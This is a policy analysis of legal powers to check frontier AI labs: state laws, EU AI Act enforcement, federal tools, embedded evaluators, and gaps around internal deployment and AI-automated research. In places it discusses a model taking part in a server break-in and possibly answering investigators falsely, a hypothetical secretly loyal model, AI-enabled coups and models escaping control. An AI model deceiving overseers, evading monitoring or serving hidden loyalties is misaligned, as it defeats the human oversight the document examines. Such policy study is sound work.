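| European Union | Yes | No clear power | Yes | Can appoint outside experts to test | Perhaps, for some AI systems | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
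| US federal | General law | General law | By agreement | Through a settlement or court order | General law, if still in force | General law (a crime) |
| United Kingdom | Personal data only | Personal data only | By agreement | Personal data only | Personal data only | Personal data only |

### California and New York

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach of SB 53, for at most $1 million per violation. The grounds include failing to file a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking the company's own safety framework, and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The ban on false or misleading statements is not limited to public ones, so it should also cover a false internal-use summary. It exempts statements made in good faith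 that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The section's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would therefore face no fine under this section for hiding an incident or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The $1 million fine is small for a large developer, at most 0.2% of its revenue. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum fine of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped both to reduce opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York also reduced the fines in its law. Earlier versions had fines starting at $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

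Cal OES must review the incident reports it receives, but the section of SB 53 that assigns this duty, reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives it no power to demand the logs behind a report, interview anyone or visit a lab. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

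Events in 2026 largely supported this. California began investigating OpenAI after the company itself announced the Hugging Face break-in. The attorney general's subpoena produced a count of OpenAI's losses of control, so a general power can work well once officials know something has gone wrong. It is much less useful for routine checks on companies nobody suspects.

New York's attorney general can sue on the same grounds as California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not give the state power to inspect a lab or order an audit. DIGIT, the state's new AI office, can itself fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration, but only after a hearing.

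DIGIT could, however, use its rule-making power to require more evidence in each report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that DIGIT's parent department has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade. DIGIT would have a weaker legal basis for creating a right to enter a lab, because the Act mentions only additional reporting and publication.

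### Audits in Illinois, and voluntary ones in California

Illinois is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Cooley (2026) sees the law as part of a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work as intended.

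Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes who may audit a developer under the Illinois law. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people who understand frontier model safety. Neither company can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the law does not require the state to approve the choice.

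The developer must give the auditor everything "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can forbid notes and copies. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe what the auditor looked at, so a reader should be able to tell whether the auditor examined the monitor's logs or only the developer's policy on monitoring.

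How much an audit reveals depends on what the company has promised. If the company says in its framework that software monitors all internal use, the auditor can ask which sessions the software covered and report any gaps. A company that promises only "appropriate" monitoring might pass despite large gaps.

In the state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor would have to check whether the company followed its own procedures for handling incidents, but not necessarily whether it reported them to the state.

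The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Senate's version allows redactions there too. The developer initially decides what to redact, so the state may learn that an auditor found a problem without learning what it was. The Senate's version also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

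A New York State Senate bill, *S. 10373* (2026), which went to committee in May, would have an outside verifier compare its findings with what a developer has told the public and the government. DIGIT would set the minimum level of access and, from 2029, developers could hire only verifiers that DIGIT had accredited. Officials could inspect the verifier's unredacted report.

California has chosen a voluntary system. Under SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to work out how it will designate "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The organisations must send the state annual reports on their own methods, funding and governance, but the state would not automatically receive their findings about a lab. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry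 of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 could still be useful, because Illinois developers will need competent auditors when California begins designating them. Developers also have a reason to volunteer for an audit. A court hearing a claim that a developer's AI caused harm can consider the audit, though the audit does not settle the case.

### The European Union's powers

The AI Office has much stronger powers than any American state, at least over models on the European market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers.

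Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In the monitoring example, it could ask for the logs. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* explains that a company can be fined merely for refusing to answer, wherever it is based. A company can also be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

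Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from EU countries. It can then request access through an API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model, or through other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention model weights, though "other technical means" could arguably include them. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, so the company does not choose who examines its model.

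Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California.

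These three articles do not clearly allow officials to question engineers or enter a lab. Separately, the Act as adopted in 2024 gave the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. Under EU law, such authorities can make unannounced visits. Nobody has tested whether this would let the AI Office enter a lab's Dublin premises to examine an internal coding agent, and the power would not extend to premises in San Francisco.

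The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers if those are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. By early December it did not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation or a fine against a developer of general-purpose models. That is not surprising after four months, but its powers to test models and fine developers remain unproven.

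Outside experts also help the Commission decide when to act. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts has existed since June 1. If the panel issues an alert about a concrete risk from a particular model, the Commission can use its investigative powers. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents. But the experts would first have to suspect a problem, which is harder when they cannot use the model.

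### What Washington could use

CAISI has the skills to test a developer's claims but cannot force a company to provide a model, logs or staff time. If a developer gives CAISI a weaker model than its own researchers use, CAISI has no legal right to inspect the company's servers to find out.

Other federal bodies have powers that could fill much of this gap. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the basis for the Biden-era survey, lets the government demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, if Congress has kept it in force. A person who wilfully refuses faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine would be trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but its executives would probably take the prison term seriously.

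The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can order companies to answer detailed questions under oath without first suspecting them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Anthropic, OpenAI and three large technology companies that had invested in AI developers, asking about their partnerships. It could send similar orders about internal monitoring if the questions related to its responsibilities, such as whether companies had misled customers about safety. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, already helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so the White House could readily call on this power.

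An FTC settlement can also require outside assessments for as long as 20 years. The commission has imposed them on technology companies after privacy failures. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken such an order.

Under federal law, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the person was speaking voluntarily. A lab executive who lied to CAISI about which model it was testing could face prosecution. But prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew the statement was false, and a company that left out something no rule required it to report would usually be safe from prosecution.

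### Britain has testers but no AI statute

Britain has the opposite problem from California. It has skilled testers at UK AISI, but Parliament has not given them power to demand access to a model. After the 2024 election the government promised to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. It does not appear to have introduced a bill to do so. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed an AI regulator in a private member's bill in 2025, but such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

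The Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, can demand documents, interview staff and carry out compulsory audits on a company's premises. These powers could be relevant to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but only for questions about personal data. The commissioner could not use them to find out whether a model was good at hacking.

### Evaluators inside the labs

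Private organizations currently do the deepest checking of frontier labs. *An update on independent evaluators*, published by Anthropic on October 15, 2026, announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

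OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

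Embedded evaluators can examine things that government testers rarely see, including how a lab uses an unreleased model. But the scope they agree to may limit their findings more than the lab's right to redact does. In METR's earlier inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, the investigators had agreed not to examine how OpenAI handled the warning signs, and this was the most important gap.

Governments can read what the evaluators publish, after any redactions and delays. Neither company appears to have promised officials the unredacted findings. An attorney general could try to subpoena them, but would need to know what to look for.

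It is also unclear what evaluators could do if they found something alarming and the company did not disclose it. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, and METR's staff are not Anthropic employees, though they have similar access. An evaluator could report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, as any member of the public can, unless a confidentiality agreement prevented it.

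### What a bank examiner can do

Anthropic's arrangement with METR leaves out much of the bank supervision to which Anthropic compares it. US regulators must examine banks on site at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller, well-run ones. At the largest banks, examiners work on site all year. Examiners can look at any of a bank's records and question its officers under oath. The regulator decides what to examine, and the bank cannot redact the findings or end the examinations.

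When examiners find a problem, regulators can order the bank to change its practices and can remove executives. Making false entries in a bank's books to deceive regulators is a serious crime. Fees paid by banks cover much of the cost of examinations. The law also lets a bank show its regulator a confidential memo from its lawyers without losing the right to withhold it from others who sue the bank, which makes candour safer. AI companies have no equivalent protection for safety reports, which is one reason their lawyers may prefer vague reports.

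Regulators with these powers can still fail to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. An AI regulator with full access to a lab would also need the confidence to interrupt a training run that was costing the company millions of dollars a day.

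### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, makes the main argument for building on the state laws. It takes its title from a phrase in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that Newsom convened after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because companies hold most of the technical expertise. Public bodies then verify what the companies say. The state avoids writing technical rules that would soon be out of date, and companies are not left to assess themselves.

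The Carnegie report recommends that California get better information about serious incidents, build up its supply of evaluators and assessors, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much depends on early decisions about which companies the rules cover and how detailed their frameworks must be. The report argues that these questions matter to other governments too, since many will want to know that a model has passed suitable safety tests before its release.

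The argument is sound, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation is right about the text of the law, and SB 813 changes little because companies can ignore it. Illinois comes closer to verification, although its officials will depend on an auditor the company chooses and a report the company has redacted.

### Would more checking work?

Some critics think serious checking is impossible or too expensive. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) raises both doubts and adds that laws like California's become outdated almost immediately. The only real cost figure so far comes from The Next Web, which reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing services. CAISI's whole annual budget would pay for only 25 such inquiries.

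The cost is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. From January 2027, both New York and Illinois will charge large developers for administering the states' laws, and a similar fee could pay for public inspectors. A law that requires an audit against the company's own framework should go out of date more slowly than one that requires a fixed technical test, because the company has to review the framework every year.

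Making an investigation independent of the developer is harder. OpenAI provided METR's computing services free, and the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages. A version of that model had taken part in the break-in, and the investigators could not rule out that its answers to them were deliberately false. Checking a sample of the work with another company's model would be an inexpensive improvement.

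Auditors who depend on the company for their next contract may also be too forgiving. Under an earlier FTC settlement, Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to assess its privacy controls. The firm found them effective for a period that included the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which an outside company obtained data on tens of millions of users. Illinois's ban on paying auditors for a particular result would not have prevented this. It would help more if the state assigned auditors, or at least had to approve a company's decision to replace one.

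Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or create a new target for spies. The concern is reasonable, because someone who stole an auditor's notes might learn how to get past a lab's defences. Requiring auditors to read the material on site reduces the risk. Banning notes and copies reduces it further, but makes the auditors' conclusions hard to check later. A better compromise would be to keep the evidence in a locked room at the lab and give state officials the right to inspect it there.

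The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem to solve. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that Illinois requires. The same small group of people already moves between government, labs and evaluators. Besides the two writers who moved to Cal OES and Anthropic, the contributors to the Carnegie report include a member of Transluce, which now assesses OpenAI, and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI. Illinois's 2028 start date gives auditors some time to train more people, but until then officials will rely mainly on evaluators the labs have invited in.

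## Training and internal use that no government sees

Legal powers to check a developer's statements are useful only when the developer is required to make statements. An American company that trains a fairly large model and never sells it may not have to tell any government that the model exists.

### One model, month by month

Suppose an American developer trains a new model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP between January and March 2027. Its staff use the model from April to July, and customers around the world get it on August 2. The company has trained a larger model before and earns more than $500 million a year. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has voluntary testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI.

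The table shows what governments learn about this model, and about an identical one that the company plans to keep for itself.

| Month | Company's work | Model planned for release | Model never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Training begins | The EU's AI Office gets a notice by January 15 that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP (AI Act, Article 52) | Nothing |
| February | Training continues | Nothing new | Nothing |
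| March | Training ends | Nothing new | Nothing |
| April | Staff start using the model | Nothing new | Nothing, unless the AI Act covers use by European staff |
| May | Internal use | Nothing new | Same as April |
| June | Internal use | Nothing new | Same as April |
| July | Last month before launch | CAISI and UK AISI probably get the model to test (voluntary agreements); the NSA and other agencies may get it for up to 30 days if the company asks for a review and the model qualifies (June 2026 order, voluntary) | Nothing, unless the company offers the model for testing |
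| August | Release | The AI Office gets the Model Report on August 2, or by August 23 with an extension (Code of Practice); any government can try the product | Nothing |

The January deadline applies if the company settles its plans on January 1. The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so for six months the AI Office knows very little except that a model is coming.

California and New York learn nothing about either model because both fall below the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, even though the company counts as a large frontier developer in both states. The company can therefore leave the models out of its internal-use risk summaries. It also does not have to give either state a transparency report when it launches a model or an incident report if a model gets out of control. Illinois's law is similar, so the result there is probably the same.

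With twice as much computing power, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, both models would count. If the company assessed the risks in April, before staff used the model widely, each state would normally get a confidential summary within about three months. For the unreleased model, those summaries might be the only documents any government received.

Satellite images would not help much. At the rates used in earlier examples, a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days would need about 19,000 H100s and 27 MW of power. A site that small could be missing from Epoch AI's tracker, and a developer of this size would probably train in a much larger data centre that also does other work.

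Suppose that in May, agents running the model break into another company's servers. If the developer plans to sell the model in Europe, the Code gives it five days to tell the AI Office. If not, only the Super Intelligence Force's October instruction to disclose incidents applies, and that instruction has no clear legal force.

If a company notified the AI Office about a model in January and cancelled the launch in June, officials would have a notice but no Model Report, and good reason to ask what had happened to the model. A company that never planned a launch would leave no such unmatched notice. The AI Office might still find some sign of the unreleased model if it had helped build one that did go on sale, because a Model Report has to describe how the company trained the model it covers.

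### What no channel reliably reports

The hypothetical company would be following every rule. Even for models that the rules do cover, officials cannot count on learning about:

- Training in progress. The EU notice can reveal that a run will happen, but not how large it will be or how it is going.
- What the strongest internal model can do. Government testers see it only if the developer offers it. Independent testers have the same problem. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested the abilities that matter for AI research, but only in public models.
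- How many copies of a model are running, and on what tasks. One agent fixing bugs and a thousand agents redesigning the training process can be the same model, and no routine filing asks for the number.
- Who may use the model without safeguards. A framework may describe a policy on access, but officials do not get a list of the people who have it or a record of what they did with it.
- How the company divides computing power among its projects. This would show whether it was moving chips from customers to research, or from safety work to training.
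- Changes to a model's goals or instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave. No federal or state law requires them to, and staff may use a version with different instructions.
- New algorithms. Signatories of the EU's Code must describe a much more efficient architecture in a Model Report, but that may arrive long after the discovery.

The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, made a similar list in 2026. It concluded that companies disclose most of this information voluntarily and in a limited way, or not at all. Companies used to publish more. In 2020 OpenAI gave details of GPT-3's architecture, data and training, and in 2022 Google published measurements of how performance depends on computing power and data. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress, but outsiders have a poor understanding of how much capability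 a developer gains by scaling it up.

### How much AI research AI now does

These gaps mattered less when a lab's internal model was mostly an early version of its next product. Labs now use their models to do a growing share of their own research, and the best figures on this come from the labs.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and counted work as AI-led if the model did most of it from a high-level request while people supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

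IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated how automated it was, so Anthropic relied on Claude to assess Claude's own contribution. The ratings may be fair, but nobody outside Anthropic could repeat them without its internal records.

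The same publication also gives figures on supervision. Anthropic's systems analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and blocked about 0.002% of them, or at least 20,000 actions in a month. Other software reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer. This could be a sensible use of scarce staff, or people could be missing a great deal, depending on how well the software picks the 50.

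In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

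A follow-up in November estimated how often agents finished a task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents in a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

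A model can also reach a worrying level of ability before release. By September 1, OpenAI had classed Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity while still preparing the safeguards for its release. The public learned of this from OpenAI.

It is less clear that AI is making AI improve faster overall. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Automating most of a research process may not help much if the remaining part is the bottleneck. Officials would want the labs' internal figures because they would show an acceleration before it appeared in public products.

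Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered all of these numbers. Anthropic wants the public, outside evaluators and governments to see more of what happens inside labs, and plans to have embedded evaluators monitor the same measures. But either company could stop publishing or switch to a measure that made it look more careful. The figures also cannot be compared, because 26% is a share of all research work and 46% is a success rate on tasks that staff chose to give to agents.

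### Could insiders misuse a lab's systems unnoticed?

Most rules on frontier AI are meant to guard against criminals, spies or the model itself. Two reports from 2025 consider the danger that the people in charge of a lab could pose.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, starts from the fact that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders, but advanced AI could remove that check by doing their work. The report identifies three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to an institution's leaders instead of to the law, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having sole access to capabilities such as hacking and strategic planning. It considers heads of government as well as executives.

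Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) focuses on internal deployment. A company that automated its own research could pull far ahead while the public saw only its ordinary products. It might then gain economic and political power that no democratic institution had agreed to or even noticed. The same secrecy could hide a model that was escaping its developers' control.

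Such misuse would happen in several of the gaps listed above. Suppose an executive asks two trusted engineers to add training examples that teach the model to favour his interests but otherwise behave normally. The model then helps to train its successor and passes on the preference. Government testers might spend weeks measuring how well the successor hacks without finding anything odd. The company would not have to report a change in the model's goals, and California's definition of catastrophic risk covers mass casualties and billion-dollar damage but not a gradual gain in one person's influence.

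There is no known case of this. The Institute for Progress calls the risk of concentrated power speculative, but notes that companies have often used imbalances of power to cause harm. It is mainly concerned about the gap between internal and public models. If a lab's staff had much better tools for hacking or persuasion than anyone else, the company would have an advantage even if nobody had planned a takeover.

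There are good reasons to doubt that a plot to build a secretly loyal model would stay hidden. A frontier lab employs many people who understand its models and read its code, and they do not always side with management. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a public letter asking the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI development. People with inside knowledge of OpenAI were also the source of the leaks about its monitoring and ignored warnings. An executive who wanted such a model would have to worry that any researcher might discover it by chance.

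This argument is strong for a project that needs a whole department but weaker for the two engineers, and it weakens further as AI takes over research, because fewer people see each step. If people review only about 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, the software that selects those 50 matters a great deal, and the people who control it answer to the executives. Signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting a boss alone.

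The visibility of large data centers also offers some protection, because a company could not secretly build another Colossus 2. But misusing existing models would not require a new data center, and from outside it would look like any other work on the same chips.

The companies' openness is evidence in their favour. They publish system cards, incident reports and now figures on automation, and embedded evaluators can see much that the public cannot. A company planning something sinister would be unlikely to invite METR in. But the evaluators examine only what their agreements cover, and the documents a company hands over would not include a secret shared by a few people.

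Agencies may also know more than they admit. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an August plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asserted that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. If so, some officials were seeing models before release and acting on what they found. The White House had a testing framework by then but kept it secret, as CBS News noted in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Intelligence officials may also have good informal sources at the labs.

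Part of the executive branch may secretly know about this activity, but outsiders cannot check, and such knowledge would not help officials who haven't been told. A coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders in September that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. Secret knowledge is a particularly poor safeguard against a coup, because the people who hold it might be the ones who misuse it.

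The sceptics are probably right about large conspiracies, but officials currently have no dependable way to detect a small change to a model made by people with legitimate access. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

Several bills in Congress would extend reporting to internal models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This is similar to New York's system, but it would improve on it by sending the documents to a federal agency with technical staff. Developers that did little assessment could still submit summaries with little information.

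The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, has a more useful trigger for reporting. A developer would have to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI. That could cover the hypothetical unreleased model, whatever its training compute. Coverage would depend heavily on how "unprompted" is interpreted, since models do most of their research at the request of staff.

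Other proposals are broader or less complete:

- Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported in September on a measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.
- A 269-page draft House bill from June would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and leave whistleblowers alone, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.
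- Anthropic has drafted a federal bill of its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in October to its safety standards, its system of checks and its effect on state laws.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has made the most far-reaching proposal on AI research itself, calling in October for companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The group's August blueprint details how such reporting could work.

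The blueprint borrows from the rules for listed companies, which file quarterly accounts and promptly announce important events in between. It would apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each quarter, they would file a confidential report on how far they had automated their research. If automation changed materially between reports, they would have to tell the government within four business days of discovering the change.

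The best part of the plan is its choice of measures. Companies would have to report figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI replaces, would only supplement these figures. Companies would also report what share of the AI's output a person examines, and whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge it and can step in before the company uses it. A company would face penalties for a knowingly false filing, but never for a truthful one alone. Officials could examine a company if its filing looked wrong.

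The hypothetical company would have to file because of its earlier, larger model. Its filing would cover research across the company, so the totals would include the work of the 6 × 10^25 FLOP model even if that model never went on sale. Officials would also see trends as they happened. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and quarterly filings would have shown part of that rise before Anthropic chose to publish it in September.

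But totals would reveal little about a particular model's abilities and nothing about a secret loyalty. A company that made a breakthrough without training anything above 10^26 FLOP would not have to file. Under the blueprint, the regulator would have to review that threshold regularly and eventually replace it with one based on capability, because more efficient methods may let models trained with less computing power match today's best.

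The direct burden on companies looks modest. BIS's Biden-era survey would have taken each company about 330 hours a year, and these reports would take more because someone has to produce the measurements. Anthropic has shown that a lab can do much of that work with its own model. The government would have to spend much more than it does now. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff for CAISI, whose present budget is $10 million. Without people who can interpret the filings, the federal government would learn about as much from them as California does from its own, even though the federal filings would be better.

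A harder objection is that nobody has agreed on what to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI publish different figures, and even METR's testers find that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A rule based on one measure could become outdated, or encourage companies to label work in whatever way looked best. The blueprint leaves the details to a regulator and would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That makes mistakes easier to correct, but the first few years of filings would still be hard to compare.

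The Institute for Progress and Americans for Responsible Innovation disagree about how much companies should be legally required to disclose. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish technical and automation data voluntarily, with legal duties only for risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that set out how models should behave. Voluntary publication reaches independent researchers, who may understand the data better than officials do. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the evidence on runaway progress is in internal systems that companies have reasons to keep private. Its argument is stronger for the most important figures, because companies have the least reason to volunteer them when they look alarming.

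Confidential filings would also be valuable to thieves. A rival could use a stolen report on which parts of a lab's research AI now does well to decide where to invest. The blueprint calls for strong security and an exemption from public-records requests. It would also have the government publish yearly totals, so Congress and the public would get some information even if only one agency held the details.

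None of these reports would expose the executive and his two engineers. To detect them, a lab would have to record who changed the model's training data and instructions and who used it without safeguards. The lab's leaders must not be able to alter this record, and someone outside the lab would have to be able to read it. The Institute for Progress suggests placing CAISI staff inside frontier companies to follow their main research projects and internal deployments. Inspectors with access to such a record would have a reasonable chance of noticing an unexplained change, though they would need to report to more than one branch of government if the president were also a concern.
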